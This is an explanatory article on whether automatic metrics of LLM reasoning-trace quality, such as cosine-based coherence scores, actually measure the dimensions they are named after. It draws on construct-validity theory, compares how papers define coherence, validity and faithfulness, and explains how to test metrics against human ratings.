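# Do automatic metrics of reasoning quality measure the dimensions they are named after?

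## What does it mean for a score to measure a dimension of reasoning?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out their working before they answer a hard question. This working is called a *reasoning trace* (many papers call it a chain of thought), and researchers split it into *steps*, often one to a sentence. A person reading a trace can separately judge qualities such as whether each step follows from what came before, whether the facts agree with the question, and whether the whole trace is coherent. Each such quality is a *dimension*, and a reader's rating on it is a *human judgment*. Careful reading is slow and expensive, so researchers also use *automatic metrics*, procedures that give a step or a trace a number without a human reading it. They tend to name the number after a dimension, such as "coherence", "validity" or "informativeness".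 Psychologists faced the question of whether a score measures what it is named after with tests of intelligence and personality, and the concepts they developed in the 1950s still shape how researchers approach it.

A small sum shows the problem. Maya buys 3 packs of 12 pens and gives 10 pens away. How many pens does she have left? A model might write:

1. Three packs of 12 pens make 36 pens.
2. Maya gives away 10 of the 36 pens.
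3. Taking 10 pens from 36 pens leaves 24 pens.
4. So Maya has 24 pens left.

The English is fluent, every sentence is about the pens, and no sentence contradicts another. But 36 minus 10 is 26, so step 3 is wrong and step 4 repeats the error.

Checking the final answer would expose this mistake. But if the model had slipped in step 3 and then written 26 in step 4, the answer would be right and the reasoning still wrong. This happens often on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, report that invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, in tests from 2024. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, add that a right answer can come from recall or a shortcut, and that answer accuracy gives a researcher little help in finding out what went wrong. Traces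 also have uses for which the steps matter as well as the answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that weaker models read traces to monitor stronger models, and that developers train small models on the traces of large ones.

### A coherence score for the pen trace

Sentence similarity is one way to score coherence. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) compare each reasoning step with the next, on the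 ground that a coherent answer should move gradually. They rescale each cosine *c* to (1 + *c*)/2, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and average the results. The pen trace has four steps and so three pairs. If the cosines were 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 (invented for the example), the rescaled values would be 0.90, 0.925 and 0.95, and the trace would score 0.925.

Correcting the 24 to 26 in steps 3 and 4 leaves every other word the same, so there is little reason to expect the score to move much, and less reason to expect it to move in the right direction. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by giving 13 embedding models a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, and two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The correct answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question 54% of the time on average, where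 guessing would give 50%. For two-digit whole numbers, the kind in the pen trace, the average was 52.5%. Embedding models built on large language models did somewhat better than older ones (56% against 51%). The test used synthetic finance sentences rather than steps of a trace, so the result applies here only by analogy, though the analogy is close.

An appendix to *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) plots the cosine similarity between the text so far and the correct answer at each step of reasoning on mathematics problems. Similarity generally rose as the reasoning went on, and the curves for correct and incorrect chains were hard to tell apart.

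Ghinassi and colleagues aim to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, and a score can help with that whatever it is called. They also report that their program gives the maximum score of 1 to a trace with only one step, which has no neighbouring pairs. A model that wrote only "Maya has 24 pens left" would therefore get the maximum score for smoothness.

### The construct, the definition and the score

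Whether 0.925 is too high for the pen trace depends on what "coherence" means. Researchers define it differently, and the score can't show which definition is right. For Lee and Hockenmaier, a step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. For example, "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nothing before it explains the 42. The pen trace is coherent by this definition despite its bad arithmetic, because both the 36 and the 10 appear before step 3 uses them. Someone who takes coherence to include logical correctness would say that the trace fails at step 3.

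The agreement with Lee and Hockenmaier's definition is also shallow. They mention random shuffling as an intuitive way to make a coherent trace incoherent. Besides the score for neighbouring steps, Ghinassi and colleagues compute a "semantic density", the average similarity over all pairs of steps, as a gauge of global coherence. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) uses a "worst-step coherence", the lowest cosine between any step's vector and the average of all the step vectors. Neither formula takes the order of the steps into account. Rearranging the pen trace as 4, 2, 3, 1 leaves both scores unchanged, provided each step gets its vector separately, although the argument now opens with its conclusion.

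The *construct* is a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from measurements, here coherence in the broad and somewhat vague sense in which people call an argument coherent. The *definition for raters* narrows the construct to something a reader can look for, such as whether each step uses only what the question or an earlier step has supplied. The *computed score* is, in this case, an average of cosines. Labeling a column of such averages "coherence" provides no evidence that the score follows the definition, or that the definition captures the construct.

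Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw nearly the same distinctions, adapted from the social sciences. They count four levels because they separate the measuring instrument from the numbers it yields. They criticize machine-learning researchers for often going straight from a broad concept to an instrument. Without an explicit definition in between, disagreement about whether coherence should include correct arithmetic gets confused with disagreement about whether an average of cosines responds to whatever coherence includes. Experts on reasoning can debate the first question without knowing any code, but answering the second requires data.

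Two papers use nearly the same computation under different names, which shows how loosely a metric's name can be tied to what it computes. Roytburg and colleagues take each step's highest cosine similarity to any earlier step and compute the share of steps above 0.85. They call this share "redundancy" and treat a high value as a fault, because the trace repeats itself without adding information. Ghinassi and colleagues treat similarity between steps as a merit that raises "coherence". A trace full of near-paraphrases would therefore do well on coherence and badly on redundancy. Both interpretations may be correct, but neither follows from the cosine similarities.

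Benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, are also often named after things they haven't been shown to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it named. The review covered tests of models, not metrics for traces, so its figures show the general practice but not how many trace metrics have the same problem.

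### Construct validity belongs to an interpretation

Many of those articles lacked evidence of *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. A researcher can report that correlation without dispute, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is disputable, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat at the news too. If X scores also correlate with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, but not with the students' career aims, anxiety becomes the better interpretation.

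On this view, it is a little naive to ask whether a test is valid. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", Cronbach and Meehl write. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that the meaning people give a score needs support, and so do the actions they take because of it. He extends this beyond tests of people to any way of summarising consistent behaviour or the qualities of objects, so the argument applies unchanged to reasoning traces.

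The pen trace's score of 0.925 is good evidence that its neighbouring steps are about similar things, but almost no evidence that the steps follow from one another. Using the score to claim that the final answer is probably right would require comparing scores with correct and incorrect answers over many problems. These are three interpretations of the same number, and each needs its own evidence, so a metric can be useful for predicting correct answers and still be a poor measure of coherence.

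Messick also names two ways an interpretation can fail, and both can affect similarity scores. *Construct underrepresentation* means the measure leaves out part of the construct, as semantic density leaves out the order of the steps. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means something unrelated to the construct raises or lowers the score. For example, a trace can get full marks by having only one step.

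Evidence that a test measures a construct under one definition need not convince someone who defines the construct differently. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while a colleague also counts repressed hostility. If data convince the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness, the same data will convince the first psychologist that it does not. Researchers therefore have to state the construct clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. Cronbach and Meehl also warn against a simple pass or fail verdict. Researchers should state how far the evidence supports an interpretation of the score, which a single coefficient can rarely express.

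### Reliability, convergent validity and discriminant validity

*Reliability* is the extent to which a score is free of random error. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg, then 74, then 67 for the same person within a minute is unreliable. A scale that shows 75 kg every time for a person who weighs 70 is perfectly reliable but wrong. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this distinction from educational testing to metrics for machine-written text. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores, so 1 means no random error. A fixed formula such as an average of cosines gives the same trace the same score on every run. This repeatability does not correct the error on the wrong step in the pen trace, because that error is systematic.

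Unreliability also limits how strongly two measures can correlate. Xiao and colleagues note that the correlation cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities. If human ratings of coherence had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfectly reliable metric could not be expected to correlate with them above about 0.71.

*Convergent validity* is agreement between different ways of measuring the same thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place it on one scale with reliability, where reliability is agreement between methods as alike as possible and validity is agreement between methods as unlike as possible. Cosine scores from two embedding models come from similar methods, so their agreement mostly shows reliability. Agreement between a cosine score and careful human readers would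 be stronger evidence of validity. An automatic metric might one day replace human ratings as the standard, as the thermometer replaced touch in Cronbach and Meehl's example. People first trusted the thermometer only because it agreed with what they felt, but it later proved steadier than touch and fitted better with other facts, such as the melting points of materials. An automatic metric would need comparable support.

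A score has *discriminant validity* when it agrees less with measures of other things than with measures of what it is meant to measure. Suppose a teacher marks spelling and handwriting separately, and the two sets of marks turn out almost identical. The neat writers may really be the good spellers, but a parent could reasonably suspect that neat handwriting raises the spelling mark. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of "social intelligence" that failed in this way in the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, so the results did not show a separate ability. Their multitrait-multimethod table sets out such correlations for several dimensions and several methods at once.

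Trace metrics can have the same problem. Ghinassi and colleagues' "coherence" scores compare a trace's steps with each other and with the answer, while their "grounding" scores compare the steps with the images, sound or video in the question. Within a given set of questions, the scores had mean rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 with one another. Cronbach and Meehl give an example of how to interpret such correlations. If creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. By the same calculation, which applies only loosely to rank correlations, two scores that correlate at 0.91 share about 83% of their variance. This overlap does not prove that either name is wrong, because coherence and grounding may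 go together in real traces. But Ghinassi and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect one underlying quantity, which they call the geometric regularity of the trace.

### Two things called validity

The word "validity" has two meanings in this field that are easy to confuse. Logicians and mathematicians apply it to arguments, and in that sense *step validity* is whether a step follows correctly from what precedes it. Step 3 of the pen trace lacks it. *Construct validity* is whether a score means what it is claimed to mean. A metric named "validity" would therefore need evidence of construct validity, beyond its name, before anyone could read it as a measure of step validity.

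Even in its logical sense, "validity" has several meanings. Lee and Hockenmaier find that some researchers call a step valid if the earlier steps entail it, or at least do not contradict it, while others call it valid if it is correct, for instance in its arithmetic. Nwadike and colleagues call a whole trace valid if each step is correct and the steps are consistent with each other and with the conclusion. They distinguish this from *faithfulness*, which is whether the trace reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer, so a model could faithfully report a bad calculation. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) uses three language models to judge traces and counts a trace as valid if it is "internally consistent and progresses coherently toward the final solution". This definition relies partly on coherence, which itself has several definitions, and a judge applying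 it could pass or fail the pen trace, depending on whether a wrong subtraction counts as an inconsistency.

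## Which dimensions have been defined, and do their names agree?

People who score reasoning traces have made several lists of the qualities and flaws to look for. The lists overlap considerably, but people often name the same quality differently or use the same word for different qualities.

### The main lists

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts the mistakes in explanations from language models such as GPT-3 into nine types. An *arithmetic* error is a wrong calculation, a *grammar* error is faulty language, and a *commonsense* error is a gap in general knowledge, such as how many inches make a foot. A *factuality* error misstates something in the question, such as a name or a quantity. A *hallucination* adds irrelevant or wrong information that is not in the question. *Redundancy* is information that may be true but is not needed for the answer, and *repetition* is a paraphrase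 of an earlier step. A *missing step* is a gap that keeps the explanation from reaching the correct answer. A *coherency* error occurs when steps "contradict each other or do not follow a cohesive story". Five expert raters looked for these errors in 965 explanations and found missing steps in 396 of them (41%), more than any other type.

Lee and Hockenmaier list qualities instead of mistakes, and aim to cover every kind of reasoning task with four. *Factuality* is agreement with reliable sources. It includes both *groundedness*, which is agreement with the question or the documents provided with it, and the truth of any background facts the model has to supply. *Validity* is step validity, *coherence* again means that the earlier steps supply what a step needs, and *utility* means that a step contributes to the correct final answer.

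An earlier version of the survey called the whole first category "groundedness", but Lee and Hockenmaier had renamed it "factuality" by the time they published in November 2025. Some papers still use the old name. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), for example, cites the survey for "groundedness, validity, coherence, and utility". The distinction matters when a trace relies on outside knowledge. If a model writes that a foot has 10 inches and the question never mentions feet or inches, the step is false but does not contradict the question. Golovneva and colleagues, however, use "factuality" to mean only groundedness.

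In *RECEVAL*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) treat a trace as an informal proof and judge it on only two dimensions, *correctness* and *informativeness*. A step is correct if its conclusion follows from the premises stated in the step and fits with the question and the earlier steps. It is informative if it provides new information that helps to derive the answer. In their example, a model has to explain what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth. It states that the Moon is a kind of moon and Earth is a kind of planet, and concludes that both are planets. This step is incorrect. It is also uninformative, because the Moon's being a planet would not help to answer the question.

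*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms *validity* and *redundancy*. A step is valid if it has no mistakes in calculation or logic, and redundant if it is valid but does not help to solve the problem. The paper's scoring model, ReasonEval, scores both dimensions.

*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) labels correctness separately and adds *relevance* and *coherence*, drawing on how teachers mark school mathematics. A step is coherent if it follows logically from the preceding steps, and relevant if it is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution. Relevance combines groundedness with utility, so a step that misreads the question and a step that is true but unnecessary both count as irrelevant. Of the six mathematics education experts who applied the labels, five said afterwards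 that judging relevance and coherence separately from correctness gave meaningful insight, and one was neutral.

The longest list after the nine types of error comes from Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, a test for process reward models, which are models trained to score each step of a trace. It has nine classes under three headings, and they name abilities of the scoring model instead of qualities of the trace:

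- Simplicity: noticing unnecessary steps (*non-redundancy*) and reasoning that loops back on itself (*non-circular logic*).
- Soundness: noticing a step that contradicts established facts (*empirical soundness*), two steps that conflict (*step consistency*), a rule applied where it does not hold (*domain consistency*), and a false statement made with great confidence (*confidence invariance*).
- Sensitivity: noticing missing conditions (*prerequisite sensitivity*) and subtly altered statements that look right (*deception resistance*), and accepting different correct solutions to the same problem (*multi-solution consistency*).

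Eight of these nine classes are types of error. The ninth, multi-solution consistency, has 165 test cases, none of which contains a wrong step. Some of the eight differ in how an error looks but not in which quality the trace lacks. Song and colleagues define domain inconsistency and overconfident error as special kinds of factual mistake, and circular logic as a form of redundancy.

### Coherence

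The disagreement over "coherence" is easiest to see with a second answer to the pen problem. Maya again buys 3 packs of 12 pens and gives 10 away, but this time the model leaves out the multiplication:

1. Maya gives away 10 pens.
2. She started with 36 pens, so she has 26 left.

Every statement in this trace is true and the answer is right, but the trace doesn't show where the 36 came from. The original pen trace showed where the 36 came from but contained a subtraction error that gave 24. Which trace is more coherent?

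Golovneva and colleagues use "coherence" or "coherency" for four different things in one paper. Under the heading of coherency, they asked raters two questions. The first was whether the whole trace makes sense, even if it fails to address the problem, on a scale from 1 (sounds like nonsense) to 5 (easy to parse). The second, labeled "Coherency and Logic", was a yes-or-no question about whether each step contains a logical deduction error, such as a conclusion that contradicts an earlier statement or lacks enough support. A rater could give the original pen trace a 5 and still mark step 3 as an error without being inconsistent. The paper also uses "language coherence" as the heading for its scores of fluency and grammar, and "self-coherency" as the label for traces whose steps the researchers had put in the wrong order.

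The table applies the main definitions to both traces. Some of the verdicts are debatable, because the definitions leave room for interpretation.

| Source and use of the word | What "coherent" means | Trace with the wrong subtraction | Trace with the missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovneva and colleagues, type of error | No contradictions, and a cohesive story | Passes | Passes |
| Golovneva and colleagues, rating of the whole trace | Makes sense and is easy to parse | High rating | High rating |
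| Golovneva and colleagues, question about each step | No contradictory or unsupported conclusion | Probably fails at step 3 | Depends on whether the rater fills in 3 × 12 |
| Golovneva and colleagues, "language coherence" | The whole trace flows naturally | Passes | Passes |
| Lee and Hockenmaier | Earlier steps supply what each step needs | Passes | Fails at step 2 |
| Do and colleagues | Each step follows logically from the preceding steps | Fails at step 3, unless raters leave arithmetic to the correctness label | Fails at step 2, unless raters also draw on the question |

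The two traces are about equal when rated on how easy they are to parse. The trace with the wrong subtraction is probably worse on the question about deduction errors. The trace with the missing step is worse under Lee and Hockenmaier's definition, even though its arithmetic and answer are right. No single score can agree with all three orderings, so how good a metric called "coherence" looks depends partly on whose ratings a researcher compares it with.

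In their catalog of datasets, Lee and Hockenmaier list the traces annotated by Golovneva and colleagues as data on factuality, validity and utility, but not on coherence, although those traces come with two sets of ratings for "coherency". This is reasonable given Lee and Hockenmaier's definitions, in which validity concerns logic and coherence concerns how much a writer has to spell out. They observe that earlier work often treats coherence as a subtype of validity.

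How much a writer has to spell out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which is labelled a necessary step in one dataset of science explanations and unnecessary in another. Most adults would not need the 36 in the pen problem explained, but a teacher marking homework might well take off a point if the solution didn't explain it.

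Theories of argument have long separated questions that the term "coherence" combines. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) organizes earlier work around logic, rhetoric and dialectic. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Rhetorical quality is about persuading an audience, and includes clarity and the order of presentation. Dialectical quality is about whether an argument helps reasonable people settle an issue, for instance by dealing with counterarguments. In these terms, a rating for being easy to parse is mostly about rhetoric, and a question about deduction errors is about logic. The lists of dimensions for reasoning traces have no clear counterpart to dialectic, perhaps because people don't usually raise counterarguments to arithmetic.

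### The same two traces under the other definitions

The missing multiplication is not an error under the two-part schemes of Prasad and colleagues and Xia and colleagues. Step 2 is correct and informative under the first scheme, and valid and not redundant under the second. For Song and colleagues it would be an error, because the trace omits a necessary premise. Golovneva and colleagues include "missing step" among their nine types of error, but they define it as a gap that keeps the model from producing the correct answer, and this trace does produce it. Their instructions to raters also mention steps that would make a trace well supported if added. A rater who followed that part of the instructions would mark this trace as missing a step, even though the definition excludes it.

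Definitions of validity also disagree about the final step of the original pen trace, "So Maya has 24 pens left", which repeats the wrong number from step 3 but makes no new mistake. Golovneva and colleagues told raters looking for arithmetic errors to consider each step in isolation and ignore problems carried over from earlier steps, so the final step passes. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) tells its language-model judges to do the opposite. In its example, a solver calculates 15% of 80 as 120 and then gives 120 as the answer. Both steps get the lowest possible score for validity, the second because it repeats the wrong answer. By that rule, half of the pen trace is invalid, compared with a quarter if only new mistakes count. Lee and Hockenmaier note that some benchmarks avoid the problem by having annotators mark only the first wrong step.

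### Faithfulness, informativeness and hallucination

Three other common names also have more than one meaning. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues use "faithfulness" in yet another sense, for whether a step actually depends on the steps before it. They warn that a model may judge a trace coherent even when one step does not imply the next.

| Word | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The steps fit the question and do not misread it or wander off (groundedness) | Golovneva and colleagues |
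| | The text agrees with the question and the previous steps (groundedness and step validity) | Lee and Hockenmaier, as the most common meaning |
| | The trace reflects how the model really reached its answer | Lee and Hockenmaier, as a second meaning |
| | A step genuinely depends on earlier steps | Sun and colleagues |
| Informativeness | The steps make use of the information in the question | Golovneva and colleagues |
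| | A step adds new information that helps to derive the model's own answer | Prasad and colleagues |
| | The same as utility, so a step helps to reach the correct answer | Lee and Hockenmaier |
| Hallucination | Information that is absent from the question and is irrelevant or wrong | Golovneva and colleagues |
| | Text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source | Lee and Hockenmaier, as the most common meaning |
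| | Only text that the source does not support | Lee and Hockenmaier, as a narrower meaning |

The original pen trace is faithful to the question because it uses the right numbers of packs and pens. Someone who only reads the trace can't tell whether it is also faithful to the process inside the model, which may have reached 24 another way and then written the steps to match.

Different definitions of informativeness can lead to opposite judgments of the same step. Suppose a model begins, "Maya buys 3 packs of 12 pens and gives 10 away." This step does well by the first definition in the table because it uses all the information in the question, but it is uninformative by the definition of Prasad and colleagues because it adds nothing new.

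Lee and Hockenmaier treat informativeness and utility as synonyms, but the two differ when the model's answer is wrong. In step 3 of the original pen trace, the model states that 24 pens are left. A reader can predict from this that the model will answer 24, so the step is informative about the model's answer. It has no utility, because it leads away from the correct answer, 26. Someone who wants to know how a model arrived at its answer may prefer informativeness, while someone training a model to solve problems will usually want utility. *Valid Necessary* (2026) also judges steps by their usefulness, using a score called "information density" to find low-utility steps that can be deleted.

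A model solving a problem about lengths might correctly state that a foot has 12 inches. If the question does not say so, the statement is a hallucination under the narrow definition in the last row, but not under Golovneva and colleagues' definition, because it is relevant and true. However, their definition, taken literally, could include the 24 in the pen trace, which is absent from the question and wrong, although most people would call it an arithmetic error.

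### Are the dimensions independent?

Lee and Hockenmaier describe their four criteria as "independent but not mutually exclusive", and explain that one step can fail several of them. If independence means that passing one criterion does not guarantee passing another, it should be possible to find steps that pass one and fail the other. The pen problem supplies plenty:

- "Maya buys 4 packs of 9 pens, which makes 36 pens" is ungrounded, but the multiplication is valid and the 36 is useful.
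- "Taking 10 pens from 36 pens leaves 24 pens" is invalid, but it is coherent if earlier steps have introduced both numbers.
- "She started with 36 pens, so she has 26 left" is useful and, given the question, valid, but it is incoherent if nothing has explained the 36.
- "Maya has 36 pens, which is an even number" is true, valid and coherent after the first multiplication, but it is no use.

The claim is broadly right, but it depends on which version of each criterion a researcher adopts, and Lee and Hockenmaier allow more than one. If validity requires that the previous steps entail a step without help from the question, the step with the unexplained 36 is invalid as well as incoherent, so the two criteria no longer differ in this case. Utility also has a narrow version, in which a step is useful if it follows a known correct solution. Every step in a correct solution is correct, so useful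 steps are automatically valid. Under the broader version, a step is useful if continuing from it tends to lead to the right answer, and an invalid step can meet this definition by luck.

The boundary between factuality and validity can be unclear too. Lee and Hockenmaier imagine a trace where Einstein is known to have died in 1955, but a later step puts his death between 1960 and 1970. The error could be a false fact or a bad inference. They say the two are hard to distinguish in everyday reasoning, where people leave many steps unstated. They also report that the language models in one study did poorly at telling factual statements from inferences.

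Sometimes a metric ties two dimensions together regardless of how people define them. The ReasonEval model of Xia and colleagues gives each step three probabilities that add up to 1: that it is correct and helpful (*p*₊), correct but unhelpful (*p*₀), or incorrect (*p*₋). The two scores are then

validity = *p*₊ + *p*₀, and redundancy = *p*₀.

If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the step scores 0.9 for validity and 0.6 for redundancy. Both scores include *p*₀, so redundancy can never exceed validity, and no step can be both highly redundant and clearly invalid. If a model makes the same wrong subtraction three times, ReasonEval cannot score the repeats as both. This limit comes from how the scores are defined, so it isn't evidence about whether real mistakes tend to be repetitive. Researchers still report the two scores side by side. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional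 Step Credit* (2026) does so to show that its shorter traces are less redundant and mostly at least as valid.

The judges in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* score validity and redundancy separately, so they could mark a step as both wrong and redundant. In the worked example, though, the wrong steps count as "necessary and informative". A wrong step can be new, and so not redundant, without helping to reach the right answer, so redundancy is not simply the opposite of utility.

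Ratings of two dimensions may be highly correlated even when the dimensions are independent by definition, just as the students with neat handwriting in a class may also be the good spellers. The definitions allow any combination of the two, but the correlation depends on how often each combination occurs in a particular group.

Suppose that raters judge 100 traces for step validity and coherence. They pass 80 on both and fail 12 on both, while 4 fail only on validity and 4 only on coherence. Every combination occurs, but the correlation between the two yes-or-no judgments is 0.70. Real traces might look like this because hard problems lead to many kinds of mistakes, and a model that loses track of its reasoning may both skip steps and draw bad conclusions.

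Researchers can instead insert the errors themselves, with no more than one per trace, as Prasad and colleagues did for some of their tests. If 40 traces are intact, 30 have only an invalid step and 30 have only an incoherent step, the correlation is −0.43. Only the mixture of traces has changed, not the definitions.

The labels that Do and colleagues collected show some of this overlap. They cover 100 solutions from each of two mathematics datasets, half correct throughout and half with at least one wrong step. The correct solutions were mostly relevant and coherent at every step, but a substantial share of the incorrect ones were also relevant throughout, coherent throughout, or both. Among the solutions to grade-school problems with a wrong step, 52% of those that were relevant and coherent throughout still reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. This comparison uses only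 about 50 solutions, so the exact figures may not hold in a larger sample. Relevance, coherence and correctness often go together, but the first two seem to provide some information that the correctness label misses.

A "validity" metric and a "coherence" metric might correlate at 0.70 because the metrics fail to separate the two dimensions, or because valid traces also tend to be coherent. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how strongly careful human judgments of validity and coherence correlate on the same traces.

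## How can one test whether a metric measures its named dimension?

The usual test is to have people rate some traces on the named dimension and check whether the metric ranks the traces similarly. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that most developers of text metrics had relied on this test, but with such different tasks, datasets and statistics that their results are not directly comparable. Agreement with ratings is also fairly weak evidence, because a metric can agree with coherence ratings by measuring something else that coherent traces tend to have, a possibility that stronger tests try to rule out.

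### Correlation with human ratings

People who check a trace for errors often record only a yes or a no, whereas most metrics give a number between 0 and 1. Golovneva and colleagues relate the two with *Somers' D*, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. To calculate it, take every pair made up of one sound trace and one flawed trace. A pair is concordant if the sound trace has the higher score, and discordant if the flawed trace does. Then

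D = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all sound–flawed pairs.

Suppose a metric gives three sound traces scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and two flawed traces scores of 0.85 and 0.80. Pairing each sound trace with each flawed one gives six pairs. Four are concordant, because the sound trace scores higher. In one pair the sound trace scores lower (0.80 against 0.85), and one pair is tied. So D is (4 − 1)/6, or 0.5. A randomly drawn sound trace is therefore 50 percentage points more likely to score above a randomly drawn flawed trace than below it.

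Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics*, gives the general definition, D = τ(X,Y)/τ(X,X), where X is the human label and Y is the metric's score. Here τ is Kendall's tau, the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs, including those with the same label. The five traces form ten pairs, six of which differ in label, so τ(X,X) is 0.6 and D is 0.3/0.6. The division matters when errors are rare. If 10 of 100 traces have an error, only 900 of the 4,950 pairs differ in label, so even a perfect metric could not get a tau above 0.18, though its D would be 1. Golovneva and colleagues prefer D because it handles such ties better.

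D depends only on the order of the scores. A metric that gave every sound trace 0.91 and every flawed trace 0.90 would get a D of 1, but a cut-off at 0.905 might fail completely on another set of problems.

### Which traces, and how many?

A D of 0.5 from five traces is very weak evidence. Newson imagines two lecturers who mark the same 17 exam scripts. The tau between their marks is 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.69, so the data fit both slight disagreement and strong agreement. He warns against treating such a result as proof that the marks are unrelated.

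SummEval is a dataset of 1,700 news summaries from 17 summarization systems. People rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (agreement with the article), fluency and relevance (covering what is important in the article). Summarization researchers have used SummEval for many of the tests that a trace metric would also need. They often work at the level of systems, using a procedure that Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) describe in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*. A researcher averages each system's metric scores over all texts, does the same with its human ratings, and correlates the two lists of averages. For SummEval, this leaves 17 data points.

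Averages can hide a lot of detail. In this invented example, three models each solve two problems. Each cell shows a human rating of step validity from 1 to 5, followed by a metric's score.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 and 0.8 | 3 and 0.9 |
| Model B | 4 and 0.7 | 2 and 0.8 |
| Model C | 3 and 0.6 | 1 and 0.7 |

The models' average ratings are 4, 3 and 2, and their average scores are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, so the correlation between systems is 1. Comparing the three models on each problem separately also gives a correlation of 1. But within every model, the worse trace gets the higher score, and the correlation over all six traces together is only 0.13. Someone could use this metric to choose between the models, but would do better to ignore it when deciding which of Model A's traces to trust.

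Averaging scores over each system's summaries also makes dimensions harder to tell apart. *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2023) reports that the human ratings of fluency and relevance in SummEval correlate at 0.61 across systems but only 0.21 across single summaries. Better training probably improves a system's fluency and relevance together.

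A metric's high correlation with human judgments across systems may also come mostly from easy comparisons. ROUGE-1 scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. According to earlier work that Dai and colleagues describe, papers on a standard news dataset reported an average improvement of 0.5 points in ROUGE-1. That work also found that ROUGE-1 ranks systems correctly when they are 5 to 10 points apart, but that its correlation with human judgments is near zero when they are only 0.5 points apart. Dai and colleagues also cite a study in which two families of metrics had rank correlations with human judgments of 0.45 to 0.59 on news, and −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical texts. A correlation found on one collection of texts may therefore not hold on another.

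Picking the highest of many correlations can also make a metric look better than it is. SummEval reports results for 30 metric variants, and the highest tau with coherence is 0.40. With 17 systems, the tau of a useless metric varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the highest tau among 30 unrelated, useless metrics would be about 0.36 on average. The real metrics resemble one another, so the fair comparison is somewhat lower, but 0.40 is still much weaker evidence as the best of 30 than it would be for one metric chosen in advance.

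Golovneva and colleagues' summary of their results raises the same difficulty. Their main tables give the highest D over all error types for each group of scores and each dataset, excluding correlations that were not statistically significant. The reported value could therefore be a repetition score's correlation with hallucination. The maximum shows that some score in the group detects some type of error. A reader has to check the detailed tables in the appendix to find out whether each score detects the error it is named after.

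The standard remedy is to choose a metric on one dataset and report its correlation on another, where it can be noticeably lower. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, describe a competition in which nine teams submitted metrics for conversation. Performance was worse on the test datasets than on the development datasets.

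### When a metric tracks the wrong dimension

Even a large correlation with ratings on new data may not show that a metric measures the dimension it is named after. Suppose a metric correlates at 0.8 with ratings of step validity, and those ratings correlate at 0.7 with ratings of coherence. The metric will then correlate with coherence at about 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7), even if it responds to coherence only through what coherence shares with validity. A researcher who had collected only coherence ratings would probably take the 0.56 as evidence that the metric measures coherence.

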